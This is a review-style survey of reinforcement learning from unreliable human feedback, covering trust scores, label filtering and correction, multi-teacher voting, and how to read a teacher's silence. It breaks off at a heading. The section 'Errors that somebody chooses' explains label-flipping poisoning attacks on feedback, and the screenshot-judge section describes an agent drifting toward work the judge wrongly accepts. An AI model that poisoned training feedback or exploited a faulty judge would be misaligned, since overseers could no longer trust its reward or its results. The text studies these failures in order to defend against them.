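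Even correct values can mislead an agent when there are several good routes. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) had a robot work out what a teacher's gestures meant. Whenever learning made an action more likely in a state where the robot had seen a gesture, the robot also treated that action as a more likely meaning of the gesture. They warn that in a maze with several best moves, the robot may settle on a different route from the teacher's and misread her gestures. Similarly, a teacher who praises only one of two equally good routes would look unreliable to an agent that prefers the other.

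A simpler approach is for the agent to follow advice only when it is unsure. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017) does this for agents in 3D worlds and also checks for inconsistent advice. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019), the agent measures its confidence by the errors of the network that predicts its Q-values. But small errors don't prove that the agent has learned the task. An agent that has only moved the cup around the middle of the table can predict its rewards there perfectly, because they are all zero.

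In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for signs of bad feedback in the agent's learning process. The agent tracks how much its policy drifts and how its uncertainty fluctuates. It groups recent experience into stable and unstable kinds, then multiplies each update by a trust value between 0 and 1. In their test, trust fell while rewards were corrupted and recovered gradually when reliable rewards returned.

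This may work well when a teacher becomes tired or confused partway through, because her feedback then conflicts with what the agent has already learned. It is less promising when a teacher has been wrong in the same way from the start. The agent makes the same observations, and therefore the same updates, in a world and its mirror image, so it cannot tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement only for the conditions they tested, and they accept that an adversary who adapts to the agent may leave no usable signs.

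### Hesitant teachers and confident ones

People often show when they are guessing. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) use these signs in an algorithm called LUNAA, which estimates how much to trust advice in each state. It calculates three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest.

One score measures how consistently the teacher recommends the same action in a state. If she recommended an action in n of her last N suggestions there, with N at most ten, that action's score is (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Nine out of ten gives 0.8, and five out of ten gives zero. Another score adapts REPaIR's best-return measure for use with advice. The last uses the teacher's response time and facial movements, on the assumption that slow answers and a restless face indicate doubt.

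Scherf and colleagues first simulated a teacher who gave bad advice in one square of a small grid. When her bad advice varied, the first two scores were enough for the agent to learn faster than it did alone. When she made the same mistake each time, the agent learned more slowly than it did alone, even with both scores. Adding simulated signs of doubt, which were misleading 5 per cent of the time, made it faster than learning alone again. The agent could tolerate hesitation over half of the correct advice, but if the teacher looked confident about half of her mistakes, it learned more slowly than it did alone.

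Real people looked confident about their mistakes in an experiment with 28 participants. A robot had to sort objects by weight, which only it could sense, but the objects and boxes had matching colours, so people advised it to sort by colour. When participants weren't told the results, they gave this advice slightly faster than their other advice, with a median of 1.60 seconds compared with 1.81. A robot that treated fast responses as a sign of confidence would therefore have placed more trust in advice that was often wrong. Once participants saw the result of each attempt, they took longer over sorting decisions than over other decisions.

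In another task, people knew that weight mattered but had to judge some unfamiliar objects. They took 2.56 seconds to judge an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds to judge a familiar one. Response time can therefore reveal a teacher who knows she is guessing, but not one with a mistaken belief. Facial movements did not clearly distinguish certain from uncertain advice, and the analysis had to exclude seven participants with beards.

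Even without signs of doubt, LUNAA learned faster from the recorded colour-based advice than an agent that trusted itself more over time. The robot's state recorded an object's weight but not its colour, and there were heavy objects of both colours, so advice based on colour would have looked inconsistent to the robot. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the simulation, even though the participants presumably followed a steady rule. Such advice would have been harder to detect if all the blue objects had been heavy.

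### When teachers vouch for one another

Agreement between teachers can replace the environment reward altogether. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, describe a system for multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning in which the teachers' combined verdict is the agent's only reward. Each teacher has a record of positive evidence p and negative evidence n, and the trust in her is

(p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

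which starts at 0.5. To reach a verdict, the system mixes a weighted vote with a Bayesian calculation, and relies more on the latter as evidence accumulates. Teachers who sided with the verdict gain positive evidence, and the others gain negative evidence. The amount is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so a clear verdict counts for more than a close one.

In one test, 50 simulated teachers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The mixture was almost always the most accurate of four ways to combine their answers. Plain voting was slightly better only when all teachers were equally reliable and correct less than 75 per cent of the time. In a grid with cliffs, five teachers with an average accuracy of 70 per cent brought the agent about 90 per cent of the way to the best policy, while a single teacher brought it about 70 per cent of the way.

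These results assume that more than half of the teachers are better than chance, which Guo and colleagues state, and that teachers make mistakes independently, as their simulated teachers do. Five independent teachers with C = 0.7 produce a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. If the teachers all make the same mistakes, the majority is correct only 70 per cent of the time, however many there are.

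A shared error also corrupts the trust scores. Suppose three of five teachers mistakenly think the cup belongs on the coaster, and all five judge a series of forward pushes. The first vote goes three to two for "wrong", which gives the three mistaken teachers a trust of 0.55 and the two correct ones 0.45. The mistaken teachers then have more weight in the next vote, which moves the scores further apart. After ten such questions, trust in the mistaken teachers is 0.89 and trust in the correct ones is 0.11. The Bayesian part of the system then treats a "right" from either correct teacher as evidence that the move was wrong.

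The system can ask again about a move it has already judged, with a probability of 1 minus the gap between the two answers. By the tenth question that probability is only about 4 per cent, so the system rarely asks again about moves on which a majority has misled it. The method of Yamagata and colleagues also treats teachers as independent, so a mistake that two of them share counts twice, but its agent also receives an environment reward that can help offset the mistake.

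Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for majority votes is of little help here because it covers sensor faults that depend on where the agent is. They say that human irrationality probably needs different assumptions.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the same idea to preferences. Their agent learns a reward R for whole recordings of behaviour and a trust α for each expert. The probability that an expert prefers recording i to recording j is

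σ( α [ R(i) − R(j) ] )

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. With a positive α, the agent believes the expert. It ignores her if α is near zero, and reverses her preferences if α is negative. The experts never need to judge the same recordings.

This formula also allows a mirror image, because changing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit a reward and its opposite equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal weight for every expert, so the larger group determines the sign. If three experts out of five preferred the coaster, the agent would learn to take the cup there and would reverse the preferences of the other two. In simulations where most experts were reliable, the agent chose the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time. With such a majority,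 it also learned good policies on four simulated control tasks, while a standard method that trusts everyone equally failed.

The method also gives each expert a single α for all situations. Hosseini and colleagues mention work by Czempin and colleagues that lets trust vary with the situation, but their method assumes that no expert consistently opposes the goal, and it uses a set of trusted labels to choose between versions of the trained model. If the agent has learned everything except which of two opposite rewards is the true one, a few trusted comparisons should also be enough to determine the sign.

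## Filtering and correcting wrong labels

A few trusted comparisons can tell an agent which of two opposite rewards is the true one, but they can't check thousands of ordinary labels. Without an environment reward to compare those labels with, the agent can still check them against each other, because similar moves usually deserve similar labels. When a teacher has said "right" to nearly every forward push from squares 2, 3 and 4, a single "wrong" among them was probably a slip. Interactive reinforcement learning has borrowed two ways of handling such slips from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled. One is to find the suspicious labels and discard or reverse them, and the other is to keep every label and correct the average.

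### Labels that don't fit

Small-loss filtering trains a neural network to predict the teacher's labels. The network's loss on a label is −ln of the probability it gave that label. If it gives "right" a probability of 0.95 for a forward push, a "right" label has a loss of 0.05 and a "wrong" label has a loss of 3.0. Networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Random errors follow no pattern, so the labels with the largest losses early in training are often errors.

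*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) applied this to agents that learn only from the labels "right" and "wrong". It adds a filter to Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. A classifier first learns from a small set of labels known to be correct. During training, the program repeatedly draws a batch of stored labels and sorts them by the classifier's loss. If the teacher is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it keeps the 70 per cent with the smallest losses. It also reverses some of the labels with the largest losses, on the reasoning that there are only two labels, so the opposite of an incorrect one must be correct. The policy and the classifier both learn from the kept and reversed labels.

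In 2020, REPaIR explicitly tried to detect and correct errors in feedback, although it needed an environment reward and CANDERE-COACH doesn't. Li and colleagues overlook REPaIR when they say that, to their knowledge, no earlier method for learning from feedback had done this.

The experimenters tested CANDERE-COACH on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. The teacher was a trained program that labelled an action as good only if it matched the program's own choice, and the experimenters flipped a fixed share of these labels at random. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, CANDERE-COACH beat Deep COACH on all three tasks, even when Deep COACH started with the same correct labels. With 40 per cent wrong, it still did better than Deep COACH, but it was unstable on the pole task and scored below the 200 points that count as success on the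 landing task. The claim that the agent learns with up to 40 per cent wrong feedback therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

The filter mainly reduces the number of labels the agent needs. With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH also learned the pole task when 40 per cent of labels were wrong, because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones, but it learned slowly. With a limit of 1,000 labels, it got worse as training went on.

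To beat its rivals, CANDERE-COACH needed a starting set of 20 to 25 correctly labelled examples for the pole, 12 for the door and 150 for the lander. Li and colleagues built these sets by marking the expert's best action in a state as "right" and every other action as "wrong". The sets are small, but a teacher must know the best action to supply them, which is more than evaluative feedback normally requires. When the starting set also contained errors, the method still worked at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent but deteriorated at 30 per cent.

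The classifier also has to keep learning, because a better policy takes the agent to states that the starting set didn't cover. In one pole experiment with 30 per cent errors, the share of correct labels among those kept rose to about 95 per cent when the classifier continued to train, and declined when it didn't.

The designer has to know the teacher's error rate, because it determines how many labels the filter treats as suspect. Suppose the designer assumes 30 per cent but the teacher is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. In a batch of 100 labels, even a perfect classifier then has to flag 30 as suspect, and 20 of those are correct. Li (2024) identifies this weakness of small-loss filters in *CANOR COACH*, a thesis on an earlier version of the method, and proposes a way to estimate the error rate from the labels.

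### Preferences and the 10 per cent problem

For preferences, the standard set of simulated faults comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. Their perfect teacher always picks the recording with the higher true reward. Each of the other five has one fault:

- The random teacher prefers recording i to recording j with probability σ(R(i) − R(j)), so close calls are nearly coin tosses.
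- The mistaken teacher gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher discounts earlier moments by a factor of 0.9 per step, so something that happened 20 steps before the end counts for 12 per cent of its value.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward from preferences on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, skipped questions and declared ties were more useful than perfect answers. Missing answers therefore seem to do much less harm than wrong ones, which supports discarding doubtful labels.

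Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, do this with thresholds, so they don't need to know the error rate. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. It then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, the lower limit for wrong labels is 2.35, so any cut-off between 0.1 and 2.35 separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. But if the model is undecided about even one correctly labelled pair, ρ is at least 0.69 and the lower limit for wrong labels is at most 0.69, so no cut-off is guaranteed to separate them.

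In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in its last update. It adds a margin to the cut-off so that it doesn't reject correct labels just because the agent has started to behave in unfamiliar ways. This margin starts wide and shrinks over time. RIME discards labels with a loss above the cut-off, unless the loss is above 6.9, in which case it reverses them. A loss that high means the model gave the teacher's answer a probability of less than one in a thousand.

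RIME has no set of correct labels to start from. Before asking the teacher anything, the agent explores and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and RIME pretrains the reward model to predict that bonus. The pretrained model contains no information about the task, but it is a better starting point than random numbers. When a simulated arm had to press a button and 30 per cent of preferences were wrong, the arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time with neither part of RIME, 26 per cent with only the pretraining, 65 per cent with only the thresholds, and 80 per cent with both.

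Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with other noisy-label methods at the same error rate. All of them build on PEBBLE, one of the algorithms in the B-Pref study. The first two columns give the total reward per attempt, and the last two give the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
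| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| With the largest losses dropped | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Simply dropping the labels with the largest losses, up to 30 per cent of the total, accounts for most of the improvement on two of the tasks. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on the hammer task.

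Label smoothing tells the reward model to aim for 95 per cent confidence in the teacher's answer instead of 100 per cent, and it hardly helped. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, vary the smoothing. Their teacher scores each recording from 0 to 10, and for two recordings whose scores differ by s, the model aims for a confidence of

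1 − 1 / [2(s + 2)²]

They write that this value approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar. But with their setting it never falls below 0.875, so the model still treats nearly equal scores as a firm preference.

RIME needs extra labels to stay robust to wrong ones. In the main experiments, all tasks used at least twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20 per cent, and the hammer task went from 20,000 labels to 80,000 at 30 per cent. With only 20,000, RIME succeeded at the task 1.8 per cent of the time.

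RIME also worked with people in one small test. Five students who knew nothing about robotics judged a simulated one-legged robot that was learning to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers conflicted with a reward written by experts, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the conflicting answers may not have been errors, since the students could have had their own idea of a good backflip.

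### Correcting the average

A designer who knows how often the teacher is wrong can correct for it without finding a single wrong label. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let p = 1 − C be the probability that the teacher flips it. The average label is then

(1 − p) y + p (−y) = (1 − 2p) y

If the teacher gives the wrong label with probability p = 0.2, the labels for a good move average 0.6 instead of 1. Dividing every label by 1 − 2p = 0.6 turns ±1 into about ±1.67 and restores the right average, because 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

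Correcting the labels raises their variance from 0.64 to 1.78. The agent then needs about 178 labels to estimate a move's correct label to within a standard error of 0.1. At p = 0.4, the corrected labels are ±5 and the agent needs 2,400. At p = 0.5, good and bad moves both average zero, so the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The correction makes an unreliable teacher's labels larger, whereas Advise gives them less weight. Advise calculates how much one label should change the agent's beliefs. The correction is designed only to get the average right over many labels, so a few labels of ±5 can badly mislead the agent.

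If all labels have the same error rate and the agent has no other reward, the correction is unnecessary, because multiplying every label by 1.67 doesn't change which policy is best. The correction matters when the agent adds the labels to an environment reward, or when the teacher makes one kind of mistake more often than the other.

Suppose the teacher calls a good move "wrong" with probability m and a bad move "right" with probability g. Good moves then average 1 − 2m and bad moves 2g − 1. The midpoint between these is g − m, and each lies 1 − m − g away from it, so the corrected label is

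[ label − (g − m) ] / (1 − m − g)

A generous teacher might label 10% of good actions "wrong" (m = 0.1) and 30% of bad actions "right" (g = 0.3). Pushing the cup forward then gives an average reward of 0.8 and pulling it back gives −0.4, so an agent gains 0.4 each time it goes through the loop that traps far-sighted agents, pulling the cup back and pushing it forward again. After the correction, "right" counts as 1.33 and "wrong" as −2, so a push averages +1, a pull averages −1, and the loop gains nothing.

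### A judge that looks at the screen

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applies this correction to an automated teacher. The agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. When it finishes a task, a vision-language model compares the final screenshot with the instruction and gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent succeeded, or 0 if not. The corrected reward is (original reward − g) / (1 − m − g).

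They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's two error rates on each system. They then trained agents on the raw or corrected answers, either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three standard tests.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
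| No further training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One agent, raw answers | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected answers | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, raw answers | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected answers | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

(The paper's conclusion says that raw answers slightly hurt performance on OSWorld, but its own table shows a gain of at least 10 points.)

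Corrected answers did better in every comparison, by an average of 5.1 points with separate agents and 1.6 points with one agent. The gain with separate agents is odd, because each agent receives one reward per task, and the correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by the same number, which should leave the best policy unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference in expectation, though it can affect how stable training is. That effect may explain the gain, for instance because a failed task now earns a negative reward instead of zero. The gain may also be partly luck, since the paper gives only one success rate per condition and no measure of variation.

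The measured error rates can also go out of date, because as the agent improves, it reaches screens on which the judge may make different mistakes. The rates are also only averages. If the judge always accepts a certain half-finished document as complete, subtracting the average rate of false approval still leaves that document with the highest possible reward, and training will lead the agent towards it.

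### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The filters fail in a similar way with the teacher who wants the cup on the coaster. She labels forward pushes "wrong", and this is the most regular pattern in the data. A classifier that learns from her labels soon gives "wrong" a probability of 0.95 for these pushes, so each of her mistakes has a loss of only 0.05. If she accidentally says "right", that correct label has a loss of 3.0, and the filter discards or reverses it. CANDERE-COACH's starting examples can prevent this only if they include the moves she misjudges.

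*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with simulated teachers whose mistakes were patterned, meaning they depended on what the recordings showed. One teacher made more mistakes the more alike two recordings were. Another made mistakes on the pairs that the agent's own reward model was least able to tell apart. RIME did significantly worse in some of these settings, and algorithms with no filter outperformed it in most of them. When language models served as teachers, their mistakes resembled the patterned kind.

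These simulated teachers are wrong more often than a confused person would be, though. Someone who can't tell two recordings apart will guess and be right half the time. But in one version of the similarity rule, the teacher always gives the wrong answer once the recordings are close enough, and the rule based on the reward model flips every label below a threshold.

Some patterns of error do little harm or even help. On the walking task, RIME handled errors tied to large differences in the force on the robot's joints better than random ones. It also did nearly as well on that task with B-Pref's short-sighted teacher (952 points) as with a perfect one (959). The end of a walking clip probably looks much like the beginning, so a teacher who ignores the beginning misses little.

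### Correct labels that look wrong

A filter can also mistake a rare correct label for an error. Suppose there is a plate in front of square 4, and the arm has to lift the cup over it. Of 1,000 labels, 980 come from the clear table, where forward pushes are "right". The other 20 come from pushes into the plate, which the teacher correctly calls "wrong". A classifier that hasn't yet learned the exception might give each of these 20 labels a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3, among the largest in the batch. Because CANDERE-COACH reverses a quota of labels, it may reverse these and train the arm to push into the plate.

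The classifier then trains on the labels it has just reversed, which strengthens its mistaken prediction that the pushes were good. Cheng and colleagues describe this accumulation of errors as a common problem with filters. In the lander task, a version of CANDERE-COACH that discarded suspicious labels but never reversed any did worse than using no filter. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors the classifier learned during training.

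RIME's filter starts with a wide margin, which gives rare labels a better chance of being kept, but the margin narrows during training. RIME therefore filters a rare label more strictly if it first appears late in training than if it appears at the start.

### Errors that somebody chooses

An attacker can exploit both weaknesses by changing very few labels. Suppose the arm rarely reaches square 4, so only 15 of 1,000 labels are for the forward push from there. A teacher who mislabels 1.5 per cent of the time at random has an 80 per cent chance of getting all 15 right. An attacker who changes 1.5 per cent of the labels can flip all 15. The flipped labels look clean because they agree with each other, and the arm learns never to make the last push.

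*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a guarantee against such an attacker. After each of K attempts, the teacher compares what the agent did with one fixed recording. The attacker sees each answer and can flip up to F answers in total. To do well in bad cases, the agent maximises its average return over the worst fraction α of attempts.

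Their defence limits each label's influence before the label arrives. The program calculates how unfamiliar the agent's latest behaviour is, as a number u, and gives the comparison a weight of

min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a cap set in advance. Labels about unfamiliar behaviour would otherwise change the estimated reward the most, which makes them the attacker's best targets. With the cap, F flips can add at most χF to the uncertainty about the reward, and the agent allows for that much when it plans.

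Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, Ni and Lai show that with high probability it grows no faster than

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dF / (κα)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The first term accounts for the randomness in honest answers, and the second accounts for the attack. For an agent that optimizes its results on the worst fifth of attempts (α = 0.2), the first term is 2.2 times as large as for one that optimizes its average result, and the second is five times as large.

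If F stays fixed, the shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero as K grows. But if the attacker keeps flipping even 1 per cent of all answers, F grows with K, and the guarantee does not ensure that the agent ever reaches the best policy. A teacher with a lasting misunderstanding has the same effect, because each repeated mistake counts as another flip.

The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the designer knows the preference curve and an upper limit on F, and that the agent can solve its planning problem exactly. In the version where the agent has to learn how its actions change the world, the attacker can't tamper with the agent's observations of those changes.

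The experiments used a tiny artificial task with two reward features, nine choices and four outcomes. With 20 flips in 6,000 attempts, the method's final regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, about half that of a version without the weights. An agent that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes had lower regret than either, because it spent less effort allowing for rewards that turned out to be false. But by 80 flips, the range of rewards it considered possible excluded the true one in every trial.

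## What the agent should conclude from silence

Filters and corrections only work on labels that a teacher has given, so an agent also needs a rule for moves that get no response. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, volunteers gave no label for 30 per cent of the moves they watched. A teacher may stay quiet because the move was fine, because it was bad and she prefers to praise, because she couldn't tell whether it was good, or because she was looking elsewhere.

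### One word of praise, then nothing

Suppose an agent keeps the average feedback for each move and takes the move with the highest average. Untried moves start at 0. The teacher says "right" to one forward push from square 3, then watches the next ten pushes from there and says nothing. The push's average now depends on the number the agent records for silence.

| Rule for silence | After the praise | After 1 silence | After 2 | After 10 |
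|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count it as zero | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Read it as approval (+1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read it as disapproval (−1) | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.82 |

If the agent treats silence as disapproval, it stops pushing after two silences, because pulling, which it hasn't tried, now looks better. That is a mistake if the teacher doesn't bother to praise every good move.

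If the agent counts silence as zero, the push's average falls more slowly and stays above the untried pull's value. But if the teacher praises a pull once by accident, the pull's average becomes 1, far above the push's 0.09.

Ignoring silence and reading it as approval give the same average here, but they differ for a move the teacher has never praised. Suppose the agent's first move from square 3 is a pull and she says nothing. If the agent ignores silence, the pull and the push stay tied at 0. If it reads silence as approval, the pull rises to 1 and the agent keeps pulling until she objects.

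Existing methods treat silence differently. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes TAMER as ignoring it and the chat-room agent Cobot as counting it as zero. *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier paper by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, argues that a reward-maximising agent has no clear way to use a zero. The agent could repeat its action, because 0 is better than −1, or try another, which might earn +1.

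COACH treats missing feedback the same as feedback of zero. In the version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), feedback is −1, 0 or 1 and multiplies the change to the policy, so a zero leaves the policy unchanged. This suits the teacher that MacGlashan and colleagues assume, who praises a move less as the agent masters it. Her silence means the move was neither better nor worse than usual.

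Agents that can detect only complaints commonly read silence as approval. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) surveys agents that learn from signals such as brain activity. Most of them detect the brain's response to an error and assume approval, or no feedback, the rest of the time. An agent that records every quiet moment as +1 can fall into a positive circuit, a loop in which it collects praise forever, because a loop that nobody complains about earns reward on every move. One argument for leaving out praise is that it prevents these circuits, and treating silence as praise removes that protection.

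### A teacher with habits

Each of these rules suits some teachers and misleads the agent about others. Dog trainers, for example, often give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a withheld treat works as a mild punishment. With a trainer who only scolds, silence would suggest that the dog had behaved well. Loftin and colleagues built this difference into an algorithm called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL).

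SABL assumes that the teacher first decides whether a move matches the policy she has in mind, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks the move was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise says "right". If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise says "wrong". A correct move can therefore meet silence because she judged it correctly and kept quiet, or because she misjudged it and kept quiet:

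P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε) μ⁺ + ε μ⁻

For a wrong move, the two error terms change places:

P(silence | wrong) = ε μ⁺ + (1 − ε) μ⁻

Take a teacher who misjudges one move in ten (ε = 0.1). She praises nine in ten of the moves she thinks right (μ⁺ = 0.1) and lets nine in ten of the moves she thinks wrong pass without comment (μ⁻ = 0.9). Her responses then have these probabilities:

| | "Right" | "Wrong" | Silence |
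|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct move | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| After a wrong move | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Silence is evidence of error, because the teacher is about 4.6 times as likely to stay silent after a wrong move as after a correct one. The word "wrong" is stronger evidence, because she is nine times as likely to say it after a wrong move as after a correct one. But she says it after only 9 per cent of wrong moves and stays silent after about 82 per cent, so the agent learns about most of its mistakes through silence.

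Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general rule:

P(silence | correct) − P(silence | wrong) = (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

As long as the teacher judges better than chance, silence is evidence that a move was wrong if she is quieter about bad moves, and evidence that it was right if she is quieter about good ones. If she is equally quiet about both, the agent should ignore silence, and SABL then weighs her labels as policy shaping does, with C = 1 − ε.

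SABL assumes that each state has one correct move and starts by treating every move as equally likely to be correct. After each response, it multiplies each move's probability by how likely that response would have been if that move were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With the teacher above and a choice between pushing and pulling, one "right" after a push makes the odds 9 to 1 that pushing is correct. Silence after the next push cuts the odds to about 2 to 1, and silence after a third makes them about 2.3 to 1 against. With four possible moves and no earlier feedback, a single silence lowers the probability of the chosen move from 25 to 7 per cent.

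No setting of the silence rates reproduces the rule that counts silence as zero, and recording a different number for silence wouldn't fix that rule. Suppose the teacher mostly complains, so the designer has the agent record +0.5 for silence and +1 for praise. If she praises the push once and then silently approves of it each time, the push's average falls from 1 towards 0.5, and the agent may eventually switch to another move. Loftin and colleagues point out that SABL would instead become more certain of the push with every silence.

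### Working out the habits

A designer rarely knows a teacher's silence rates in advance, so Loftin and colleagues extended SABL to I-SABL ("inferring" SABL), which lets the agent estimate those rates during training.

The agent can work out what a teacher's silence means wherever explicit labels have already established the correct move. Suppose the teacher has praised nearly every push from squares 2 and 4 and said nothing about nearly every pull. She evidently praises good moves and says nothing about bad ones. If she has also said nothing about pulls from square 3, the agent can conclude that those were probably wrong too.

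I-SABL does this for all states at once by expectation-maximisation, the procedure that Yamagata and colleagues used to estimate C. It starts from a guess at the teacher's intended policy. It then considers every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1 and weights each by how well it would explain the teacher's responses if that policy were correct. With these weights, it chooses for each state the move with the highest value of

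α × (praises − blames) + β × (silences)

and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The number α depends on the assumed error rate. The number β averages the evidence from silence over all the combinations, so it is negative for a teacher who mostly praises and positive for one who mostly blames. If the agent knew the habits of the teacher in the example exactly, β would be −0.69 times α, and three silences would count for about as much as two "wrong" labels.

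I-SABL needs some explicit labels before it can learn what a teacher's silence means. If the teacher has only been silent, the agent can't tell whether the teacher stays silent after good moves or after bad ones, because it can make either explanation fit by swapping which moves it considers correct.

### Dogs, rats and dog trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online by asking people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog had to learn the correct direction for each point separately. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended a session when they thought it had learned the task or never would.

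The researchers classified each session by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. Of 227 sessions, 93 were balanced, with frequent responses to both. Another 125 were reward-focused, with frequent responses only to correct moves, while 6 were punishment-focused and 3 were inactive. Earlier versions of the paper give these as numbers of participants, but only 169 people took part. About 8.5 per cent of the feedback people gave was wrong.

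The reward-focused majority may not represent people in general, because Loftin and colleagues recruited partly from online dog-training groups, including one for positive reinforcement. In the first of their two studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned a small fee and a bonus if the agent learned well, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. The count excludes sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task, which may have removed some reward-focused trainers whose silences the agent had ignored. Even so, an ordinary user's silence probably contains less information than a dog trainer's.

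The agent's appearance made no significant difference to trainers' strategies. In sessions where the dog cried out when punished, 24 per cent of trainers were reward-focused, compared with 8 to 15 per cent when it didn't. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such factors influenced people's strategies, although their tests found no significant difference.

In the first study, dogs that used SABL learned all 12 directions in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for an averaging agent that ignored silence and 19 per cent for one that counted silence as zero. SABL ignored silence too, because the researchers had set it to expect a balanced teacher. Its advantage must therefore have come from how it used explicit labels rather than from interpreting silence. For example, it counted only the last label for each move, which let people correct a slip, whereas the averaging agents added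 up all the labels. The averaging agents' similar results suggest that ignoring silence and counting it as zero worked about equally well here.

The second study did test the use of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two learned the first three-quarters of the directions about equally quickly, and I-SABL did better only after that, as one would expect, since it needs labels before it can interpret silence. SABL did much worse than in the first study, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of dog trainers. Three-quarters of the sessions in the second study began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44 per cent in the first, so SABL was ignoring much more of what the teachers conveyed.

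Many people dropped out. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 71 of the 126 people in the first study finished training at least one dog, and 51 finished two. In the second study, 26 of 43 finished at least one and 18 finished two. (The later analysis of strategies counts 105 people who finished at least one, eight more than the two studies' combined total of 97.) The success rates cover only sessions that participants formally ended. If people tended to close the page when a dog seemed hopeless, the true rates are lower, especially for the weaker algorithms. But they may have left for other reasons, and the published figures don't show which dogs they abandoned.

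### What a wrong assumption costs

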